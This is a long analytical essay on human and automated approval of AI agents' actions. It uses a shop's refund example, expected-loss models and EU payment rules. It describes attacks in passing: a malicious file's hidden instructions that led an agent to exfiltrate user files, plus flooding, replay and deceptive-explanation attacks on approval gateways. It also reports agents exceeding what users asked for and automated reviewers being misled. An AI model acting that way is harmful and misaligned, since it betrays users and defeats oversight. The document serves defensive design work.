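*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more of agents' pull requests over time. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code from GitHub's Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin. Some of this rise could be justified trust in agents that write good code. However, reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which the paper takes as a sign of habituation. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 points, 35 percent became stricter. Reviewing a pull request is slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

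In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review approval prompts and code. Sixty-four percent said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type without close review, which wasn't reliably different from the 67 percent among the rest. An employer therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully will also review actions carefully before approving them.

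Among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups is the likelier explanation. Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, was the only habit associated with closer checking of several risky action types.

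These are self-reports from a paid, unrepresentative sample, but they do show that supervising agents is tiring even when it is worthwhile. Although 83 percent said agents reduced their workload, 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### When people switch the prompts off

People who tire of prompts often remove them, and the approvals they grant instead can be much broader than a careful designer would offer. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python` or `node`, which is close to allowing everything because those programs run whatever code the agent gives them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.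 Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command that begins with `python`, so the problem isn't limited to one product or to naive users.

The habit also grows with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's research that new users of Claude Code let all actions through automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Experienced users do so about twice as often, according to Anthropic, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to supervise by interrupting instead of approving each action. That can work for code, because a developer can undo a bad edit, but not for a refund, which the customer may have received before anyone intervenes.

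*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without approval, and in 31, prompts gave the user too little information to decide. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, doesn't show what the command will do. Incident reports can't show how often agents running without approval cause damage, because people don't report runs that go well.

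These habits shouldn't be read as a considered choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that someone who repeatedly clicks "allow" may be tired or in a hurry to deliver, and that a system shouldn't infer that she wants it to make the same decision for her in future. If a shop's software offered to approve all future refunds automatically after a staff member's tenth click in a row, it would be making the offer just when she was least likely to think about it.

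### Asking less often without reusing approvals

**Batching** lets a reviewer handle requests in groups while still deciding on each one. The staff member with 60 requests an hour needs 30 seconds to read each one and 10 to put down her other work, so handling them singly takes 40 minutes of every hour. If she reviews 30 at a time, every half hour, she puts down her other work only twice and needs just over 30 minutes. However, the average request then waits about 23 minutes for a decision instead of 2. Few customers would notice that delay in a refund, but a coding agent would spend most of the day idle. A batch also lets the reviewer see a total, and with 30 refunds on one screen she might notice that the same customer appears four times. But a long list makes it tempting to add an "approve all" button, and anyone who presses it without reading has approved 30 requests without considering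 each one.

**Approving a plan.** An agent can list everything it intends to do and ask once. For a broken parcel, the plan might be to refund 80 dollars on order 1001, email the customer and close the complaint. If the enforcement point allows each listed action once and nothing else, approving the plan grants a set of single-execution approvals together. The reviewer can see how the steps fit together, which she couldn't see from separate prompts, but she can't react to anything the agent learns along the way. Plans also tend to be written in ordinary prose, and "refund the affected customers" would be as open-ended as the instruction to fix grades and notify everyone. If a plan specifies its actions more exactly, the agent will have to come back with a new one more often.

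A sandbox removes the need for many approvals by limiting what the agent can damage. Claude Code's sandbox, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), uses operating system features to restrict the agent's changes to chosen folders and its network connections to approved servers. As in Codex, the agent needs approval only to go beyond those limits. Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use.

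A reduction of that size would cut the reviewer's load from 108 requests an hour to about 17, and the average time from arrival to decision from 5 minutes to 35 seconds. But the remaining requests are probably the difficult ones, and if each takes 2 minutes to read, the average rises to about 4.7 minutes. That is still a better use of her time, because she spends it on the actions most likely to need a decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives similar advice for the company's automated reviewer. If too many routine actions need review, it recommends widening the sandbox to cover them before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

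Sandboxes take work to set up, and each new capability may need its own configuration. They can also have security holes. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Cowork was allowed to connect to Anthropic's servers because it needed them to function. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox didn't block the upload because every connection was to an approved address. More fundamentally, a sandbox can't replace approval for an action whose purpose is to affect the outside world. For example, an agent can test a refund in a sandbox, but it has to act outside the sandbox to pay the customer.

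The remaining option is to let a second model, an automated reviewer, decide. Wang and colleagues' survey of products as of April 2026 described risk-based screening of prompts as an academic idea that no product had adopted. OpenAI released its automated reviewer for Codex that month, and Anthropic made its own the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. OpenAI reports that, with its reviewer, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In OpenAI's snapshot of 720 requests, the reviewer rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and asked the user about the other 3.

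Anthropic's reviewer runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check on anything the first one flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's original tests, the two checks together blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. They missed about nine of 52 real cases (17 percent) in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10 percent of invented cases of the same kind, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Both companies present these systems as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee.

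Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. This is weak support for the tester experiment's result, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data.

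When an automated reviewer approves an action, there is no record of a person's decision. If the shop's accountant asks who approved the refund on order 1042, the answer is that nobody did. The reviewer can also reuse an earlier approval without anyone noticing. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because she had approved a similar action earlier in the session. It might therefore allow a second refund because she approved the first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

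## How reuse changes the expected loss

A reusable approval spares the reviewer many ordinary requests, which leaves more attention for the rest, but it also lets some harmful actions run without anyone seeing them. The larger of these effects determines whether the shop loses more or less money. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how they combine.

### A model of the shop's refunds

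Suppose the agent makes N refund requests a week, and k of them are harmful, perhaps because customers' messages contained hidden instructions. Each harmful refund costs the shop L if it goes through. Let c(N) be the chance that a reviewer who faces N requests catches a harmful one. If every refund needs its own approval, the expected weekly loss is

*k(1 − c(N))L*

Now suppose a staff member grants a reusable approval for most ordinary refunds, so that the reviewer sees only N′ requests. A share s of the harmful requests also fits this approval. Those refunds run unseen, but the approval's limits hold the cost of each to at most M. The other harmful requests still go to the reviewer. The expected loss is then at most

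*k[sM + (1 − s)(1 − c(N′))L]*

Suppose k = 2, L = 1,000 dollars, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful requests when she faces 200 requests in a week and 90 percent when she faces 20. With single-execution approvals, the shop's expected loss is 2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1,000 dollars.

A narrow reusable approval might cover refunds of up to 150 dollars to the card that paid for the order, so that only a quarter of the harmful requests fit it (s = 0.25, M = 150). On average, 0.5 harmful requests run without review, for an expected loss of 75 dollars. The other 1.5 go to the reviewer, who misses one in ten, for an expected loss of 150 dollars. The total expected loss is 225 dollars.

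A loose approval might cover refunds of up to 1,000 dollars to almost anyone (s = 0.8, M = 1,000). The requests that run without review cost 1,600 dollars and those the reviewer misses cost 40. The total loss of 1,640 dollars is more than the shop lost when it asked about every refund.

These figures treat the harmful requests as if they arrived by chance. An attacker who knows the approval's limits will try to stay inside them, which means s = 1:

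| | Harmful requests arrive by chance | Attacker fits every request inside the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Single execution | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Tight reusable approval | $225 | $300 |
| Loose reusable approval | $1,640 | $2,000 |

Agents can also take unrequested actions within an approval's limits when no attacker is involved. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying within the allowed workspace.

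### Limits on value and target

Setting the two formulas equal gives a threshold for M of (1 − c(N))L, here 500 dollars. Below it, the reusable approval has the lower expected loss for any value of s, provided the reviewer is at least as careful with fewer requests. This is because each unseen refund costs less than the average harmful request does when a person is checking. If M is 1,000 dollars, the reusable approval has the lower expected loss only while s is below about 44 percent, and an attacker can raise s above that.

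A limit on value lowers M, while a limit on target (who can receive the money) mainly lowers s. Either would fix the loose approval if harmful requests arrived by chance. A cap of 150 dollars would cut its loss from 1,640 to 280 dollars, and a target limit that reduced s to 0.25 would cut it to 650. Against an attacker, the cap limits the loss from two refunds to 300 dollars. A target limit helps only if the attacker can't benefit from a payment to an approved recipient.

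A limit on the number of uses helps much less here. To spare the reviewer 180 requests, the approval must allow at least 180 uses, which is more than enough for two harmful refunds. The limit becomes important when an attacker can raise k, since 180 refunds of 150 dollars come to 27,000 dollars. This is the earlier problem of small effects that add up, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between AI agents on blockchains, also describes. The remedy is again a cap on the total, but if the shop's ordinary refunds average 80 dollars, a weekly cap below 14,400 dollars would interrupt normal business. A cap per customer or per hour can be much tighter.

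The model lets the shop choose s and N′ separately, but in practice improving one tends to worsen the other. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, compares three widths for an "always allow" rule: the exact command, any command with the same beginning, and the whole tool. A wider rule produces fewer prompts but covers more things that can go wrong. The tight approval in the example spares the reviewer 90 percent of all requests but covers only 25 percent of the harmful ones. That is possible only if harmful refunds differ from ordinary ones in a way software can check, such as a larger amount or a different card.

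The guide also suggests treating "always allow" as "allow once" on a phone, where the user can't read what the rule would cover. In the model's terms, she can't judge s or M when she grants the approval.

### How much attention does reuse buy?

The assumption that the catch rate rises from c(200) = 0.5 to c(20) = 0.9 is generous. Without it, the tight approval has an expected loss of 825 dollars instead of 225. The next table repeats the calculation with other catch rates, keeping everything else the same.

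| Catch rate with many and with fewer requests | Single execution | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90%, as above | $1,000 | $225 | $1,640 |
| 50% and 50%, no gain in attention | $1,000 | $825 | $1,800 |
| 90% and 90%, careful at any volume | $200 | $225 | $1,640 |
| 5% and 17%, as in Anthropic's tester experiment | $1,900 | $1,320 | $1,932 |
| 60% and 33%, as in Yan's study | $800 | $1,080 | $1,868 |

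Even the tight approval does slightly worse than asking every time if the reviewer stays careful however many requests arrive. The tight approval saves $580 if the reviewer's catch rates are like those of Anthropic's testers, but $400 of that comes from the $150 cap and only $180 from better attention.

In Yan's results, unlike in the illustration, people with standing rules approved more of the unrequested actions that reached them, at 67 percent compared with 40 percent among people who decided on every action. This doesn't prove that fewer prompts made them less careful, because they were asked only about actions that their own rules sent back. But it does mean the shop shouldn't count on the extra attention without measuring it.

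*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the same problem. Its reviewer catches every harmful request until she has handled a set number of requests. Her reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 percent. If the decline starts after 25 requests, she would catch all the harmful requests in a queue of 20, but about 38 percent of those spread evenly through a queue of 200.

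In that simulation, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42 percent got through when she saw only 64 percent of actions. Turan acknowledges that some form of this result follows almost automatically from the assumed decline, and nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers. The starting point is also optimistic, since people miss things even when they are fresh.

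*Habituation at the Gate* found a rise in approvals that was tied much more closely to the number of reviews a person had done than to the calendar date. Reusable approvals might therefore slow such a rise by reducing the number of reviews, but one quiet week probably wouldn't restore a reviewer's earlier caution.

The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer sees. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on harmful requests. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55 percent of the harmful ones. Those who saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. Adding a summary of those steps' combined effect lowered this to 24 percent, though the further drop could be due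 to chance.

Better prompts could therefore cut the shop's loss without any reuse. If reviewers missed 24 percent of harmful requests instead of 55 percent, the shop's expected loss under single execution would fall from 1,100 dollars to 480. But with the best design, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The experiment can't show whether a reviewer would keep reading that much detail through 200 requests.

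The model leaves out the reviewer's time, but at the earlier estimate of 20 cents a review, sparing her 180 requests saves only 36 dollars. When each action can cost 1,000 dollars, the main reasons for reuse have to be saving the reviewer's attention and reducing delay.

### The Agent Step-Up gateway

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested reusable approvals as part of a system called Agent Step-Up. Their October 2026 experiments used simulated approvers and language models, with no human participants. They also audited existing agent software and gave formal proofs about the design.

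Agent Step-Up is a gateway that runs on a separate machine and enforces a policy, which allows an action, refuses it or requires approval. Much as in the first refund example, the gateway stores an action that needs approval, binds the approval to the action's digest and runs the stored action once. The user decides on her phone, on a page that shows the stored action's tool, recipients and other arguments. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. If she approves, a passkey on the phone (a cryptographic key used in place of a password) signs a message that includes the digest.

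The user can also tick "allow similar" to create a reusable approval. It works with one tool in one session, and it has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a cap on the total amount. The amount can vary up to a cap and free text can vary up to a set length, but all other arguments, including recipients, accounts, file locations and web addresses, must always keep the values she approved. By default, the gateway also requires a new approval once a user's agent has carried out five actions or spent $200 within ten minutes, regardless of any reusable approvals. Few of the commercial designs described earlier have even two of these limits.

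Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials of attacks by a compromised agent, comparing Agent Step-Up with eight other arrangements. These ranged from no approval at all to versions of the same gateway that each lacked a particular protection. The simulated approvers included:

- one that compares the whole request with the user's task and never makes a mistake
- one that reads the main details but misses some differences, such as a changed name in an email address one time in five
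- one that approves without reading 30 percent of the time and otherwise checks perfectly
- one that believes the agent's explanation whenever it can see it

Another simulated approver became more likely to approve as it received more prompts. Each combination of attack, design and approver had 20 trials when the approver's decision involved chance.

In the replay test, the agent tried to repeat an 80-dollar payment by reusing its approval. This always succeeded with unbound approvals, which covered a session or run without naming the action, and never succeeded against the full design. The result follows from how the two systems work, so it confirms that the software worked as intended but doesn't estimate how common the attack is.

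The results of these trials also depended heavily on what the approver saw. In a separate set of 609 attacks where the agent lied about its action, 54 percent succeeded when the approver saw only the agent's description, and 3 percent when a perfect approver saw the gateway's version. But for the approver that believed the agent's explanation, the gateway's version made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation from the page. Fifteen language models acting as approvers refused 30 percent of harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98 percent when they read the gateway's.

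### Why reuse helped one approver and harmed another

In another scenario, the agent tried to email a new recipient using an approval for routine status emails. Kodathala and colleagues compared Agent Step-Up with a version that showed the same details on the agent's own machine but offered no reusable approvals.

| Simulated approver | Attack success without a reusable approval | Attack success with one on offer |
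|---|---|---|
| Attentive, but misses some differences | 0.20 (4 of 20 trials) | 0.00 (0 of 20) |
| Careless, approves unread 30% of the time | 0.30 (6 of 20) | 0.70 (14 of 20) |

The two versions also differed in where the approval took place, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reuse. But they gave the same result in 137 of the 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and the three exceptions all involved this attack, so the reusable approval probably caused the change. With 20 trials each, the exact size of the change is uncertain.

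Without a reusable approval, the email to a new recipient reaches the approver as an ordinary request, and the attentive approver is programmed to miss the changed address about one time in five. With a reusable approval, the gateway compares the address with the one already approved and catches even a one-letter change. Reuse helps here because a person who sometimes makes mistakes no longer has to check every request. The person decides once, and the gateway applies that decision exactly.

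The careless approver may grant the reusable approval without reading it, and as Kodathala and colleagues explain, this also approves its later uses. In a simplified example, an agent tries to make five harmful payments to the same account and has to stop at the first refusal. If each payment needs its own approval, an approver who lets each request through 30 percent of the time will allow an average of about 0.43 payments. If one reusable approval covers all five, the average is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The average is higher with reuse because the approver has only one chance to stop the agent, rather than up to five.

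The expected-loss formula assumes that the reusable approval was granted correctly. If the approver has a probability g of approving the wrong thing, and the approval can pay out at most T in total, the possibility of a mistake adds at most gT to the expected loss. With g = 0.3, this is at most 225 dollars for an approval covering five payments of 150 dollars, and at most 1,500 dollars for one covering five payments of 1,000 dollars. This is another reason to cap the total, even when the approval fixes the recipient, because the approver may have accepted the wrong recipient.

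### Flooding and fatigue

An attacker can also send requests until someone approves one, which is called flooding. Agent Step-Up allows one waiting request per session, limits how often the agent can ask and locks it out after three refusals. Against the attentive simulated approver, flooding always succeeded without such limits and succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials with them, depending on the policy. This roughly matches the chance, about 49 percent, that an approver who misses one harmful request in five will approve at least one of three (1 − 0.8³).

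Flooding also undermines the model's assumption that the shop controls N′. A tight approval may reduce the reviewer's ordinary requests from 200 to 20, but a compromised agent can add new ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer let a hidden harmful action through 40 percent of the time once there were 50 routine actions around it. A policy that sent only 26 percent kept the attack from succeeding until there were about 100 routine actions. Asking less often let the reviewer handle a larger flood before she became overloaded, but it didn't prevent overload.

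Kodathala and colleagues also tested fatigue, assuming that each prompt in a session made the next approval more likely. Under their central assumption, attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the gateway prompted for every action, 62 percent when it never prompted, and 31 percent when it prompted only about amounts and new payees. Of those 31 points, 25 came from actions that the policy allowed without a prompt. Prompting selectively therefore helped a little overall, but the unseen actions offset most of the benefit, as they do with the loose approval in the model. The ranking of the policies also depended on the assumed rate of fatigue.

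Reusable approvals had no effect in that test because none of the tasks involved repeating a similar action. The trials therefore don't show whether reuse makes people more careful with the remaining requests. Most of the tight approval's advantage in the first example depends on the assumption that it does.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) varied the number of uses directly, giving two language models 48 ordinary tasks each under different forms of approval. With approvals that matched a type of action, the models completed 14 and 18 tasks when each approval allowed one use, and 22 and 26 when it allowed three. The system still checked every call separately, and none of the 864 attack attempts caused harm under any form of approval.

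This is modest evidence that a few extra uses can make an agent more useful without obviously weakening security. But in an earlier run without any protection, the same two models carried out only 1 and 7 harmful actions in 144 attempts each, so there was little harm for any design to prevent. Tong and colleagues also caution that the runs don't establish how large an effect the extra uses had.

### What simulated approvers leave out

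Kodathala and colleagues set the simulated approvers' error rates themselves, including the 20 percent rate at which the attentive approver missed the changed recipient. The trials can therefore show how a design turns human errors into losses, but not how often people make those errors. A simulated approver also doesn't remember that a supplier changed banks last month, or call a colleague when a second odd request arrives. A person might be warier after one suspicious email, or might trust the gateway's page enough to stop reading it. Kodathala and colleagues make no claims about how often people catch attacks and leave that to a future user study.

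Human experiments suggest that the careless approver is more realistic than the attentive one. The careless approver misses about 30 percent of harmful requests, while people with ordinary prompts let through 40 percent in Yan's study, 55 percent in Hossain and colleagues' and 86 percent in Anthropic's. The tasks differed too much for a close comparison, and better prompts helped considerably. Still, a designer who plans for the attentive approver assumes more care than people showed in any of the three studies. None of them offered a reusable approval with limits as narrow as Agent Step-Up's, so it's unknown how often people would tick "allow similar" without reading what it covers.

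## Conditions under which an approval can be reused safely

Since nobody knows how carefully people will read a reusable approval, its limits have to work even when the approver makes a mistake. One way to judge the limits is to imagine the most harmful set of executions they allow. If the approver would accept that whole set in advance, the agent can reuse the approval safely. This test is stricter than the comparison of expected losses, where a tight approval only had to do better on average, but the shop doesn't have to guess how often attacks occur or how many a reviewer would catch. Six conditions follow from this test.

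### Limits on what the agent can do

An approval is easiest to reuse safely when the shop can undo the action or when repeating the action changes nothing. Otherwise, one mistaken approval can cause permanent damage repeatedly. A refund that the payment system holds for 24 hours meets this condition because the shop can still cancel it. An instant refund to a card does not, because the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money.

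A hold only helps if somebody looks at the refunds before it ends. If staff check only on Fridays, a Monday refund whose hold ends before then is irreversible in practice. An action may also be harmless to repeat on one target but not on many. Marking order 1001 as "under review" a second time changes nothing, but marking 500 orders could stop a day's deliveries. Even looking up an order can do harm if the agent can also send email, because it could pass on what it read.

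An approval should also fix or cap every argument that could change who gains, who loses or how much. A staff member might approve refunds of up to 80 US dollars, on orders delivered in the past 30 days, to the card that paid for the order. The agent can then choose among those orders, but can only refund the person who paid. If she doesn't specify the card, the agent can send 80 dollars to a stranger. Omitting the currency is a less obvious mistake, but 80 Kuwaiti dinars are worth more than 240 US dollars.

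Text is harder to limit than money, because even a short message to a customer can contain a false promise or a harmful link. An approval for a template with gaps for the name and amount would be safe to reuse, but an approval for any message under 200 characters wouldn't. Saved plans are also often too loose. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which an employee books a shuttle to work with an agent's help and saves the steps for next time. The plan is a list of instructions in ordinary language, so it is easy to edit but may not specify the date or price. The employee can reasonably reuse the plan, but she should approve each payment separately.

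Small refunds can add up, so the approval needs a cap on the total as well as on each use. An approval for refunds of up to 80 dollars, with one per order and at most 400 dollars a day, meets this condition if the shop can afford to lose that much, but does not without the daily cap. If five staff members each grant this approval, the agent can pay out 2,000 dollars a day unless the enforcement point counts all the refunds together. Because the daily cap resets at midnight, a single approval that lasts 30 days allows 12,000 dollars in refunds. The approver should see that figure before she agrees.

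### Changes between one use and the next

An approval can be reused safely only if the approver's reasons hold for every later execution or the software rechecks them each time. Suppose a shop recalls a kettle and promises 80 dollars to everyone who bought one. A single approval for these refunds meets this condition because the purchase records won't change, and the enforcement point can confirm before each payment that the shop hasn't already refunded that customer. An approval for all future refunds to one customer, granted because she rarely asks for any, does not meet it because every refund makes that reason less true.

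A short expiry time can sometimes replace a recheck. If a shop updates its prices once a year, a staff member can safely assume they won't change in the next hour, but she can't assume the same about a customer's account balance.

Untrusted input, such as a customer's message, also shouldn't be able to steer the action within the approval's scope. Otherwise an attacker can exploit whatever the approval leaves open, even without hidden instructions. For example, if an approval lets an agent refund any customer whose complaint it believes, a customer could get a refund by falsely claiming that a kettle arrived broken. An approval to refund orders that the warehouse has scanned as returned meets this condition, because the customer's message doesn't affect the scan.

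The software that decides whether a request fits the approval needs the same protection. If a language model reads the customer's message to classify a refund as "routine" or not, the message can influence the classification. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends fixed rules for classifying risk. A model can suggest a classification, but the rules must recheck it.

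### Ending an approval that goes wrong

Even careful approvers can make mistakes, so a reusable approval needs an end date, a way to withdraw it and a record of its uses. The refund approval meets these requirements if it ends at midnight, any shift leader can withdraw it, and the log links every refund to it. It is unsafe to reuse if it has no end date and only the person who granted it can withdraw it, because incorrect refunds could continue while she is on holiday.

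A simple calculation shows how much early withdrawal helps. Suppose the agent makes r refunds an hour of up to v each, someone withdraws the approval after t hours, and C is the cap on the total. The loss is then at most

*min(C, rvt)*

Without a cap, six 80-dollar refunds an hour could add up to a loss of 3,840 dollars after eight hours. A 400-dollar cap stops the agent after 50 minutes. Someone who notices the problem after half an hour can limit the loss to 240 dollars, but noticing at lunchtime saves nothing that day because the cap has already stopped the agent.

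### Which conditions can replace one another

| Condition | Necessary? | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is reversible or harmless when repeated | No | A cap on the total loss |
| Every consequential argument is fixed or capped | Yes | Nothing |
| The total is capped | Usually | Reversal in time, or an action that is harmless to repeat on every target in scope |
| The relevant facts are stable or rechecked | Yes | A short expiry time, if the facts change slowly |
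| Untrusted input can't steer the action | No | Caps low enough for the shop to lose the full amount |
| The approval expires, can be withdrawn and is logged | Yes | Nothing |

Reversibility and a cap on the total can substitute for each other because both limit the final loss. Tightly restricting an action's arguments can also make untrusted input less dangerous. If an approval fixes the order, the amount and the card, a customer's message can only influence when the agent pays and how often it tries.

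But caps only work for harm the shop can count. One email can reveal a customer's medical condition to her employer, so a limit of five emails a day doesn't make an open-ended approval to send email safe. A cap also can't replace an end date, because an attacker can still exploit an unused approval, as happened with SwapNet.

### A decision procedure

A shop can start with single-execution approvals and allow reuse only if the proposed approval passes every step:

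1. Keep single execution if requests are rare, because reuse would save little work.
2. Keep it if the action could change the agent's permissions, its settings or the log. The agent could otherwise use one approval to remove the limits on all the others.
3. Fix or cap every argument that matters. If the enforcement point can't check one of them, keep single execution.
4. List the facts behind the decision. If one could change before the approval expires and software can't recheck it, keep single execution.
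5. Assume that an attacker chooses everything the approval leaves open, and calculate the largest possible loss before it expires. Lower the caps until the loss is acceptable, or keep single execution.
6. Set the end date, name the people who can withdraw the approval and link every execution to it in the log. A person decides on any request outside the limits.

A shop might issue a week-long approval for refunds on broken parcels, with a cap of 400 dollars a day. Any customer can claim that a parcel arrived broken, so the shop could lose 2,800 dollars over the week. If it will accept a loss of at most 700 dollars, the daily cap has to fall to 100 dollars, which is enough for one 80-dollar refund. The approval would then save so little work that the shop might as well review every request. If the shop requires the warehouse to scan the returned parcel before each refund, a claim alone is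 no longer enough to get one, and the shop might reasonably accept the 400-dollar cap.

### European exemptions for repeat payments

European law requires payment providers, such as banks, to use strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer has to prove her identity in at least two independent ways, for example with a password and a phone, and for online payments the provider must also tie the proof to the amount and the payee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lists the payments for which a provider may skip this check. The main exemptions for repeat payments are:

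| Exemption | What stays the same | Limit on each payment | Limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring payments | Amount and payee | The agreed amount | None |
| Trusted payees | Payee | None | None |
| Low-value online payments | Nothing | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments in a row |
| Contactless payments in shops | Nothing | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments in a row |

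A payer authenticates when she sets up, changes or first starts a series of recurring payments. A subscription of 10 euros a month can then continue without another check, but raising it to 11 euros requires a new one. She also authenticates when she creates or changes her list of trusted payees. The provider may then skip the check for payments of any size to anyone on the list.

The low-value exemption has one limit on the total amount spent and another on the number of payments, and the provider may use either one. Read literally, both limits count only earlier payments, so someone who has already spent 100 euros could make one more payment of 30 euros, for a total of 130. Under the limit on the number of payments, she could make six payments of 30 euros, or 180 in all. An agent's reuse policy should state whether its limits include the current execution, and applying both limits would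 make the policy stricter.

These exemptions show how one limit can make up for the lack of another. Low-value payments can go to anyone, so the rule caps their amounts. Recurring payments have no overall cap, but the payee and the amount can't change. The exemption for trusted payees is the riskiest to copy, because an agent with a similar approval could pay a supplier any amount, even if the supplier is dishonest or the invoice is inflated.

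These rules also differ from approvals for agents. For a low-value payment or a trusted payee, the provider skips the proof of the payer's identity, but the payer still decides on and starts each payment herself. Later payments can go ahead without a new decision only if they are part of a recurring series. The recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* similarly distinguish between services that start payments, which can obtain consent for each payment, and services that only read account information, which can obtain a standing mandate for chosen accounts.

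Another exemption lets a provider skip authentication for a payment below a certain amount if the provider's fraud rate is low enough and a real-time check finds no warning signs, such as unusual spending. If the fraud rate exceeds the permitted level for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption until the rate has been acceptable for a quarter. A shop could similarly suspend a reusable approval when too many refunds turn out to be wrong, although it shouldn't wait six months.

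It should also calculate the error rate for unreviewed refunds separately. Suppose that in one quarter staff review $100,000 of refunds, including $100 paid in error, and the agent pays $10,000 without review, including $300 paid in error. The combined error rate is about 0.4 percent, but the rate for unreviewed refunds is 3 percent. Under the European rule, whether a provider may continue depends on a combined rate, but providers must also record fraud under each exemption.

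The rules also affect who pays for fraud. According to the law firm Sidley (2019), the merchant's bank is liable if it requests an exemption for a card payment, while the cardholder's bank is generally liable if the payment falls outside the authentication rules because the merchant started it without the cardholder. Making the party that skips a check pay for the fraud gives it a reason to be careful. An employee who clicks "always allow" usually has no such reason, because the company bears the loss.

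### What the new payment legislation changes

The EU is replacing its payment law with a new Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee has since backed the package, with a plenary vote planned for 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably from late 2028, so the current exemptions still apply. The European Banking Authority still has to update the technical standards that contain the exemptions' numerical limits, and the amounts could change.

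The law firm Arthur Cox expects the new rules to clarify when authentication is necessary, particularly for payments that a merchant starts. An earlier draft, in Better Regulation's *Article 85 Strong customer authentication*, exempted payments that the payee starts without any involvement from the payer, as well as refunds from the original payee to the payer, which would include the shop's refunds. That exemption wouldn't make it safe for an agent to issue refunds without approval, because authentication protects customers against unauthorised payments from their accounts, whereas a mistaken refund takes money from the shop.

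The new regulation also makes some mistakes easier to correct. The Paypers reports a payer's provider will have to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, unless it has good grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. Banks will also have to provide a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given other companies to use their accounts. This would make old permissions easier to find, but the habits of Ethereum users suggest many customers wouldn't withdraw them.

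### Standard changes in IT

IT departments have a form of reusable approval called a standard change. The term comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, and means a low-risk change that staff understand well and have fully documented. Replacing a laptop or restarting a web server in a set way might qualify. Someone assesses the risks and authorises the procedure once, and staff can then follow it without asking again. If they change the procedure, it needs a new assessment.

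Here the manager approves a method, usually one that staff have already used successfully. For the shop, the method might be to check that the warehouse has scanned the parcel, refund the original card and email a standard receipt. This works well if the agent starts a fixed script for those steps, but less well if it reads the procedure and decides how to follow it, because a language model may act differently the next time even though the procedure hasn't changed. In that case, the enforcement point would have to check each action as well as the name of the procedure.

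### AWS's advice on reusable approvals

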